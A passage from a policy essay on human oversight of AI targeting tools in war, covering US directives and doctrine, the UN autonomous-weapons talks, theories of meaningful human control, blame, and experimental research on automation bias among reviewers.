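The law of war applies whatever software a commander uses. It requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. In the case of the lorries, those would include another look if there was a practical way to get one. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time and sources the commander has. The law clearly requires people to make these judgments, but it does not specify how long they must take.

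Targeting doctrine sets out how American forces choose what to attack. Its April 2026 revision also makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area and for obeying the law of war, whichever automated tools they use, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. It tells the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Making commanders answerable gives them a reason to be careful, but it does not give them more time or a second source of information.

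However, the same document suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It predicts that AI will shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it and speed up operations. The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

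Some of the uses of AI that the doctrine expects could improve review. It describes software that compares data from several platforms to check whether information about a target is accurate. Targeting experts who spoke to Bloomberg hoped for automatic comparisons with public sites such as Google Maps, which could flag oddities for a person to examine. Such a check might expose an outdated database entry, unless the second source got its information from the first.

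A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision took several years, drew on exercises and war games, and added material on reducing civilian harm. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Outsiders therefore depend on Bloomberg's quotations and cannot see whether other passages set firmer rules for the approval step.

### The update ordered in 2026

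On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update must fit a policy of faster adoption, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It must also respect the chain of command, and commanders remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment". It refers to human oversight only once, when it criticizes America's competitors for having little regard for it.

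The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct them as needed. Having a human on the loop could satisfy that definition, since it does not require approval before the system acts. But the definition applies to AI across national security and does not change the directive's standard for weapons. The memorandum also ordered a separate policy within 90 days on the use of AI in national security systems, and rules on decision-support software might fit better there.

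The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published an updated directive by early December 2026. It may be late, or it may have revised the policy without publishing it. Congress should learn of even an unpublished revision, because a law passed for the 2024 fiscal year requires the defense secretary to report and explain any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service.

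The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to prepare for wider use of uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a 30 November memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new command to reach its first stage of operation. The command is to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters.

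The order to update the directive came a few months after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic supplied AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran. According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. This position was stricter than the directive, which allows weapons that pass the required reviews to select targets.

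NSPM-11 directs agencies to make sure that no supplier can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the forces depend. It also directs them, with limited exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it names no company. Those terms seem to leave a supplier little room to enforce a human-approval rule through its own software.

The Pentagon's interest in keeping control is understandable, since a company that could switch off a tool in wartime would hold a power that belongs to the chain of command. But giving the Pentagon control does not make the model more accurate, so it does not address Anthropic's concern about reliability. The dispute centred on weapons that act without human approval, not on all uses of AI in targeting. Models such as Claude can also help people identify likely targets, and Directive 3000.09 does not regulate that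 use unless the software forms part of a weapon.

### Congress and its auditors

A Senate version of the annual defence bill would extend the directive's language to attack planning. NOTUS reported in mid-2026, before the bill had reached the Senate floor, that it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon. For fully autonomous weapons, it would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress.

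The planning clause would apply to the analyst and the commander in a way that the directive does not, but the bill does not specify what human judgment should involve. A headquarters that gave its reviewers 43 seconds per target could claim to have incorporated human judgment, and a court or committee would have no figure to test that claim against.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the coming update could take people out of the decision to kill, and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for more information about it. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that innovation could make a policy outdated within six months. Michael Horowitz, whose job as a Pentagon official in 2022 included updating the directive, was less worried about another revision because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human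 role in decisions about force into law.

People also have to apply the rules in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. They included tools to identify targets and process surveillance. The GAO questioned one official from each project and compared the answers with six tenets for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report published by KJZZ. Six officials had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

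Ten projects cannot represent more than 300, and some were still at an early stage. The tenets are also separate from Directive 3000.09. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, said they come from a memo and lack the force of a department instruction. The answers therefore do not prove that any project broke the rules on weapons, but they show that a team can build military AI without knowing whether anyone will check how it performs in use. Without that check, the Pentagon would struggle to learn the error rate, which it needs to estimate the catch rate.

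The office that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with recommendations to deal with the shortage and define the oversight office's duties more clearly, but had done neither by 22 October. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

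### Should the standard have a floor?

Weapons differ too much for one rule about review time to suit them all. A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles may have only seconds, too little for a five-minute review of each shot, while a planner choosing a bridge to attack next week has days. The United States holds that the level of human judgment should depend on the weapon's function, the setting, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. The US government has also argued, in another 2018 paper, that automated targeting functions can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, a benefit that could be lost if manual control were always required. The directive's central phrase has lasted through more than a decade of technical change, which is some evidence that its flexibility is useful.

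The objection is that a standard flexible enough to fit every circumstance may not prohibit anything. In the targeting cell with 10,000 recommendations a day and five reviewers on duty, each recommendation gets about 43 seconds. Even if the cell's software counted as part of a weapon, the directive sets no minimum review time. It also doesn't require reviewers to check a source independent of the software, or require more reviewers when the queue grows. If an officer objected that the pace was reckless and therefore inappropriate, a superior could reply that a fast-moving war made it appropriate.

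The directive does set requirements beyond that one word. Using an untrained operator, or a screen that hid the system's status, would breach it. These are minimum standards of a kind, but they are mostly set when the department designs and fields a weapon, while workload can change suddenly. A reviewer may have passed every course and work at a well-designed screen, then receive ten times as many cases after a war begins.

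A minimum standard need not be the same for every weapon. The Pentagon could keep the general phrase and require each programme to record the shortest review time, the sources and the staffing with which its operators had shown they could reject wrong targets. If the workload exceeded those limits, the unit would have to hold cases back, add people or get a commander's written permission to continue. The missile-defence crew's minimum review time would be measured in seconds, and the targeting cell's would be much longer. Senior reviewers already ask for a demonstration of human judgment before they clear certain autonomous weapons, so this would extend a familiar procedure to semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software.

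Such limits would have drawbacks. Tests would take time, and an enemy who learned the limits might try to overload the reviewers with decoys. A minimum review time can also become the norm, since a unit told that three minutes is enough has little reason to take four on a difficult case. Commanders would need some freedom to depart from the limits in an emergency. But if the limits were recorded, an investigator could later establish that a commander had departed from them, which isn't possible when the only standard is the word "appropriate".

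## What does "meaningful human control" ask for?

"Meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British disarmament group, and is the main rival to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group urged the government to commit to such control over individual attacks. It used the word "meaningful" to exclude control in name only. In 2014 it wrote that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control.

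Another of its 2013 papers, *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, divided the idea into information, action and accountability. The people who plan an attack need to know about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a particular object has come up as a possible target. Someone must take a positive step to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. An officer who clicks "approve" for a building on a ranked list has taken the positive step but may not know why the building is on the list.

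The phrase soon reached the United Nations. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, and states moved them to a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Later drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. The group's chair asked whether using the new term meant conceding that people may exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon picks its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. By September 2026, one side event at the talks had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

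### One approval, two accounts

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre analysed the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Both men had worked on the rival American standard, and Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. They thought any standard had to make sense for weapons already in use, many of which people fire at targets they cannot see. They proposed three elements: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information to ensure the attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context; and the military has designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

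*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, derives two conditions from a theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person controls an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. The conditions apply to the whole system, which includes people and institutions as well as software. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

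Suppose an officer in the targeting cell has 43 seconds to review a building that the database lists as a barracks. The soldiers left years ago, and families now live there. Her screen shows an aerial picture, a confidence score and the database entry. The picture shows a large building, as she expected, and she approves the strike.

| Condition | Does the approval meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
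| Informed, conscious decision | Only in part | She acts deliberately but has had no time to look beyond the label |
| Enough information to ensure lawfulness | No | Nothing on her screen shows who lives there now |
| Tested weapon and trained operator | Unclear | It depends on whether anyone tested reviewers at this pace |
| Tracking | No | The soldiers' departure changed neither the recommendation nor her answer |
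| Tracing | Probably not | She knows she may be blamed but not that the software relies on old records |

The condition about information has a weakness because it refers to what the operator knows. An officer who sees no cause for doubt on her screen could claim she knew enough. To fix this, someone has to ask what she could have found out and whether the cell gave her the means to do so.

Tracking doesn't depend on the officer's state of mind. If she had an hour with the same database, her decision would be more deliberate, but the cell still could not respond to the soldiers' departure. If she had live video of children in the courtyard, it could. If the cell instead corrected the database, the building would drop off the list before she saw it. The system would then track the relevant fact even though she still had only 43 seconds and contributed nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven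 would accept that result, since they also apply their account to self-driving cars, whose designers can exercise much of the control in advance. So their account does not imply that an approval step is necessary or sufficient.

Tracing can fail even when a unit has many knowledgeable people. A records clerk may know that the barracks entry is out of date but not that it feeds a target list. An engineer may understand the ranking but assume that the records are current. The commander who set the pace may not know that the entry is out of date or that the target list relies on it. Each has part of the understanding that tracing requires, but nobody has enough. The armed force could fix this by making one person learn how the whole chain works and accept responsibility for it, which would be more useful than adding another signature at the end.

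Both accounts are easier to apply to a single case than to a weapons programme. Neither sets a threshold for how much information is enough or how reliably a system must respond to reasons. A tester could partly test responsiveness by altering facts in an exercise, such as turning some barracks into housing, and counting how often the cell's decisions change. The reviewer's catch rate would measure the human contribution. People would still disagree about whose reasons count, because a commander's wish to keep up the tempo is also a reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that the relevant reasons are moral ones, but armies and their critics disagree about how to weigh those.

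### Who wants a treaty, and why

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants binding rules for particular kinds of weapon. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering fighters, at serious risk of unlawful attack. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and criminals.

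The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons' attacks on objects to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It illustrates the danger with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. As with the old barracks, a machine can identify the bus correctly and still fail to detect that its status has changed. The ICRC's restriction rules out the whole class of such targets instead of relying on an operator to notice the change.

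Campaigners want a wider ban. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of some 270 groups that Human Rights Watch helped found, would prohibit systems that target people or that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and would require such control over all others. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) justifies this by arguing that people can be meaningfully accountable only for weapons they meaningfully control. Article 36 still focuses on information, its original concern. In a 2025 briefing, the group said one major omission from the UN draft was a clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its effects where they use it.

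Many governments also want a treaty. By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's members (70 of 128), according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). At a preparatory meeting that month, Austria argued that states need legal clarity rather than "a myriad of national approaches", according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Others see a gap in accountability, because the law of war places duties on states and individuals, not machines, and they doubt that these duties are specific enough when a machine picks the target.

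Russia and the United States reply that existing law is sufficient, and both prefer national guidelines to new international rules, though they use different terms. Russia told the same meeting that human control is an important part of complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form it takes. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

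The United States prefers "judgment" because "control" might be read as requiring manual control of the weapon throughout. During the final round of talks, it also sought flexibility in how people exercise that judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

Russia's position shows that a government can endorse "human control" without changing anything if it alone decides what counts as control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch cared more about the content than the term. It was willing to accept "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and it wanted the text to prohibit systems that lack such control, whatever term the drafters used.

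### The text of September 2026

The draft had contained that prohibition in November 2024, when it barred the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, replaced the ban with a statement that such judgement and control "is needed" to keep the weapons within the law. It did, however, say that states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out autonomously. States should also make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

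Under the same draft, states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The drafters did not define the term or name any measures, so a government could comply by adding a slide to a training course or by regularly testing reviewers with wrong targets planted among correct ones. Stop Killer Robots regards automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control. If it is, a duty to limit it only "as much as possible" seems a weak response.

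The experts adopted their final report by consensus overnight on 4–5 September 2026. The non-binding report still recognises that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it by insisting on late changes. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those last cuts matter for both accounts of control, because an operator who cannot predict or explain what a weapon does will struggle to make an informed decision, and investigators will struggle to trace the result to someone who understood it. Human Rights Watch did not list the automation-bias clause among the cuts.

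Even the position of the word "human" was disputed. In comments on a late draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended attaching it to both "judgment" and "control". The automatic transcript of the chair's presentation a week later has "control and human judgment", so someone could argue that the control need not be human.

The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained on 3 September why he had removed a paragraph on the manufacture of unlawful autonomous weapons, as recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text. The American delegate said his country's remaining concerns were largely technical. He wanted the text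 to state existing law accurately and mark clearly what went beyond it. That is a fair demand of a legal text, although it also favours states that want no new obligations.

The report then went to the CCW's Review Conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol as one possibility, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states had supported binding rules on a short timetable, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The CCW works by consensus, so one objection can be enough to stop a new measure.

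Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before. Both descriptions are accurate, because the states have moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument, but those that oppose binding rules can still block them.

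### Why decision support falls outside

Even a binding treaty might not cover the officer with 43 seconds. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the September report, which defines such a system as weapons and other technology that together can find, choose and fatally attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". If the software can only recommend and a person must approve, a person intervenes. The quoted passage does not set a standard for that intervention, so a click after a brief look could be enough to exclude the system from the definition.

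The automation-bias clause therefore doesn't cover the person reviewing a ranked list, whose whole job is to accept or reject machine advice. A weapon that attacks without human intervention has no approver at the moment of attack, though the clause could still apply to the commander who launches it or to someone who supervises it. Similarly, the December limits on numbers would restrict how many engagements a weapon undertakes on its own, but not how many targets a cell asks one officer to approve in a day.

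The boundary is less clear than this suggests. EJIL: Talk! points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final wording requires only that they operate together. The chair maintained that the two wordings meant the same thing. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a separate program may analyse the data and a third component may fire, and their roles can change with the circumstances. The definition also depends on what a combination can do. Read literally, it could include targeting software that sometimes feeds an autonomous weapon, even on a day when a person approves every strike.

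As under the US directive, the same program might fall under the definition in one setting but not in another. This makes sense for a treaty about machines that attack by themselves, but it gives an armed force little reason to improve the officer's review and some reason to add a nominal approver to a system that would otherwise face restrictions.

Two other initiatives do cover decision support. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It expressly includes decision-support systems, as well as uses such as payroll. Under one of its measures, people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits, make judgments that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias. This measure applies directly to the officer,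 but the declaration is not legally binding, and training cannot give her the time or independent evidence she lacks.

In 2024, the UN General Assembly opened a separate discussion of military AI with a resolution proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The resolution asked for states' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, and informal exchanges followed in Geneva in 2026. Governments can use these exchanges to discuss targeting software without first settling whether it is a weapon, but the exchanges currently have no mandate to negotiate rules.

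### The person who takes the blame

Nearly everyone at the UN talks agrees that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The December draft made states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible at all times for their decisions about autonomous weapons. Under that principle, a commander cannot blame the software for a wrongful strike. But it does not settle which person should answer for the strike, and the easiest person to identify is the one whose name is on the approval.

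The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on the operators, even though the control-room light for the stuck relief valve showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

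The officer in the targeting cell fits the pattern. She did not choose the database, the pace or the number of colleagues on duty. If the strike kills a family, an inquiry will find that she had the authority to refuse and didn't use it. That would be true, but the next officer would still have the old database and the 43 seconds.

One reply to Elish is that naming an approver still deters recklessness. Someone who expects to answer for a strike has a reason to ask for another picture, check the date on a record or refuse an order to hurry. Without a named approver, those habits depend on conscience alone. Commanders have long been answerable for attacks whose details they could not personally check, partly so that they build staffs to check for them. Elish's argument is also too lenient if it excuses everyone who works with a machine.

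A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 supports both sides. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. It also found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but had not classified her correctly, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Holding the driver responsible was not arbitrary, because she could have watched the road. But punishing her could not deter the managers who had cut the crew.

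Deterrence can only affect what a person can change. The officer can refuse a target that looks wrong, and it is reasonable to hold her to that. But she cannot give herself seven minutes or discover a fact that none of her sources contains. Fear of blame may also push her toward approving strikes, because her superior may know by evening if she lets a real target escape, while an inquiry into a wrongful strike may take months or never happen. If an army punished only wrongful approvals, her safest course would be to reject almost everything.

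To deter carelessness without making the reviewing officer take the blame for other people's failures, an armed force could also log the names of the others responsible. The officer would answer for ignoring what she could see, whoever maintains the database for leaving the barracks entry unchecked, and the commander for giving five reviewers 10,000 cases a day.

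## How readily do people accept wrong advice from a machine?

Blaming an officer for missing something on her screen is fair only if people in her position usually notice such things. Since the 1990s psychologists have tested this by giving people a machine that is right most of the time and recording what they do when it is wrong. They call acting on wrong machine advice an error of commission. An officer makes one if she approves a strike on farm lorries that the software has labelled a military column. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning, such as overlooking a clinic beside the target because the software hadn't flagged it.

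### The cockpit experiments

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students worked alone through eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. Their main job was to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

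Half the students had an automated assistant that announced these events and told them what to do. It handled 88 of 100 events correctly, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the assistant could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

Students who had the assistant overlooked an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it missed, while those without it overlooked 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Students followed about two-thirds of the assistant's six wrong instructions (3.92 on average) and so caught about 35%, even though the screen also showed the correct reading. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one.

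The assistant still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who didn't. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on healthcare, similarly reports that most studies find decision support improves overall performance, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. An armed force that compared only average accuracy would rightly count such an assistant as a success, but would miss that its people were now making a kind of mistake they had rarely made before.

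The students underestimated the machine's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. However, the more strongly students felt that the assistant had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges, the more errors of both kinds they made.

### Pilots, controllers and a targeting game

Professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. That pattern came from an analysis after the fact, so it may only mean that careful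 pilots are also the ones who feel accountable. The study still gives a reason to doubt that an officer will check more carefully just because a rule makes her answerable.

The pilots were also likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that were not there. In a later inquiry, an officer might likewise honestly testify that she saw military vehicles in a picture that shows none.

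In a 2007 experiment, the early study closest to the work of a targeting cell, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman gave 18 people a simulated command task in which they chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. One version of the software only organised the information, while others recommended decisions, and the software was right either 60% or 80% of the time. At 80%, wrong output reduced people's accuracy more when the software recommended a decision than when it only organised information. At 60%, wrong output from both kinds of software reduced accuracy. A ranked target list is closer to a recommendation than to organised information, so the result is a reason to worry about the format of such lists as well as their error rate.

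### How checking lapses

A common explanation is that people handling several tasks at once cannot pay attention to everything, so they watch the ones that aren't automated. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that attention plays a central part both in people's failure to monitor automation and in their acceptance of its wrong advice. They found these effects in experts as well as novices.

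Attention cannot be the whole explanation. If the students who had the assistant in the flight task had simply shifted their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than the others. They did not, and they found the work just as hard. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of the research, also found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard work to check. Lyell and Coiera linked the bias to mental load in general, but warned that few studies had reported whether their results differed significantly from those of a control group. In a prescribing experiment from the same year, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were wrong, but neither interruptions nor more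 complex tasks made this worse.

People also accept wrong advice because the machine's answer takes the place of a search for evidence. An analyst with no recommendation has to study the picture to reach an answer, but one who is given a recommendation already has an answer, and further study can only confirm it or create extra work. Skitka describes two ways this can lead to an error of commission. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may look at it and give it less weight than the machine's advice. Putting a second picture on the screen would help an officer who hasn't looked at other evidence, but would do little for one who has looked and discounted what she saw.

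How readily people defer may also depend on the kind of message. Clinicians reportedly defer most when a machine advises that a case is normal (*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*). In targeting, the equivalent would be a message that no civilians are present. The reviewer would have nothing specific to examine and would have to search the whole area to refute it.

### Why a good record makes errors harder to catch

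The same article lists three conditions in which people are least likely to catch a machine's errors: the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. The first is a problem because every developer is trying to make systems more reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey drew on experiments in which people monitored automation while doing other tasks. Those whose automation had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose automation varied between better and worse periods. Each correct recommendation gives a reviewer some evidence that checking is unnecessary, and she has no reason to start checking again if the system's performance stays steady.

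Some of this decline would occur even in a reviewer who never got bored. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who wants to do as little damage as possible should reject a recommendation when

P(this much suspicion | wrong) ÷ P(this much suspicion | correct) > (1 − p) ÷ (p × w)

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong and w is how many times worse it is to approve a wrong target than to reject a correct one. As p falls, the right-hand side rises, so she needs stronger grounds for suspicion before she rejects anything.

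The table shows how a reviewer with a d′ of about 1.9, as sensitive as the careful ones in the invented targeting cell, would perform if she always used the best threshold.

| Weight on a wrong strike (w) | Catch rate when 5% are wrong | Catch rate when 1% are wrong | Wrong targets approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | falls from about 36 to 9 |
| 10 | 73% | 40% | falls from about 14 to 6 |

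With the higher weight, software that makes errors a fifth as often reduces wrong approvals by only a little more than half, because the reviewer, though behaving sensibly, catches a smaller share of the errors.

Better software still leads to fewer wrong strikes in both rows. But it could lead to more if reviewers relaxed further than the improvement justified. Suppose an update cut the cell's errors from 50 a day to 30, and the careful reviewers came to trust the software so much that they caught only 20% of errors instead of 60%. They would then approve 24 wrong targets a day instead of 20. The commander would see more accurate software and fewer rejections, and would probably conclude that things were going well.

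### Random advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested deference in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight pictures in succession for 650 milliseconds each, and each picture was marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The experimenters reminded them that mistakes could mean the deaths of children.

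The robot's advice was random and contradicted participants half the time, whether or not they were right. In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants changed their identification in 58% of the cases where the robot's advice contradicted it, and their accuracy fell from 72% on their first answers to 54% after the contradiction. In an online experiment with 423 people, participants changed their identification in 67% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

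The robot's body and voice made little difference in the online experiment. People switched in 65% of disagreements with a machine that gave its verdicts only in a text box, compared with 68% for an animated humanoid that talked and gestured. This is one of the more useful findings for targeting because military software generally looks more like the text box.

When the robot agreed, participants who repeated their first answer became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was uninformative. An officer whose software confirms her first impression may similarly feel that she has had a second opinion.

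It is harder to say whether the participants were foolish to defer. They had seen the picture for less than a second, rated their confidence at about 55%, and got no feedback that would have shown the robot was unreliable. The robot had told them it was programmed to process imagery but could make mistakes. Someone who is unsure of her own memory and believes the machine is better has a reason to switch. Holbrook and colleagues argue that people might have become suspicious of an adviser that disagreed half the time. That is fair, but over 12 rounds some participants may have taken the disagreements as a sign of their own poor memory. The flight students had less excuse, since they could check a gauge they knew was right.

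### Radiologists with the picture in front of them

Radiologists are a better test of skilled people, because they are trained to judge images and can study them. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. They also saw ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

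| Experience | Suggestion correct or comparison reading | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. They had to look at each image to rate it, which suggests that some of them saw the evidence and discounted it, though others may just have looked less closely.

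The experiment is a limited guide to what happens in hospitals. The product was fake, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong. An answer also counted as correct only if it matched the exact rating, so a wrong answer did not always mean a missed cancer.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases. They caught the error in the rest, a far higher rate than in the experiments above. Even so, 10% of cases ended in unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

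### Advice from language models

All of this evidence predates 2025 and comes from machines that gave an alarm, a label or a short verdict. A language model can write a paragraph explaining why a building is probably a barracks, cite its sources and answer questions. There is still little evidence on how people respond to wrong advice in that form. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a recent review, describes a randomised trial in which physicians used a state-of-the-art language model for diagnosis and showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong.

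*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that people defer more to fluent prose than to a bare label, because assured language can convey more confidence than the output deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives a philosophical reason to expect this effect. People often detect a human expert's mistakes through hesitation, incoherence or a poor argument, and Lange thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure.

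A written explanation could also help a reviewer. An officer who reads that a building was listed as a barracks several years ago can question whether it still is one, while a confidence score of 92% gives her no such detail to question. But the explanation may omit the date, or be so fluent that the old record sounds current. Researchers could test whether explanations help by giving two groups of reviewers the same wrong targets, one group with a label and the other with a written explanation.

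### Rejecting good advice

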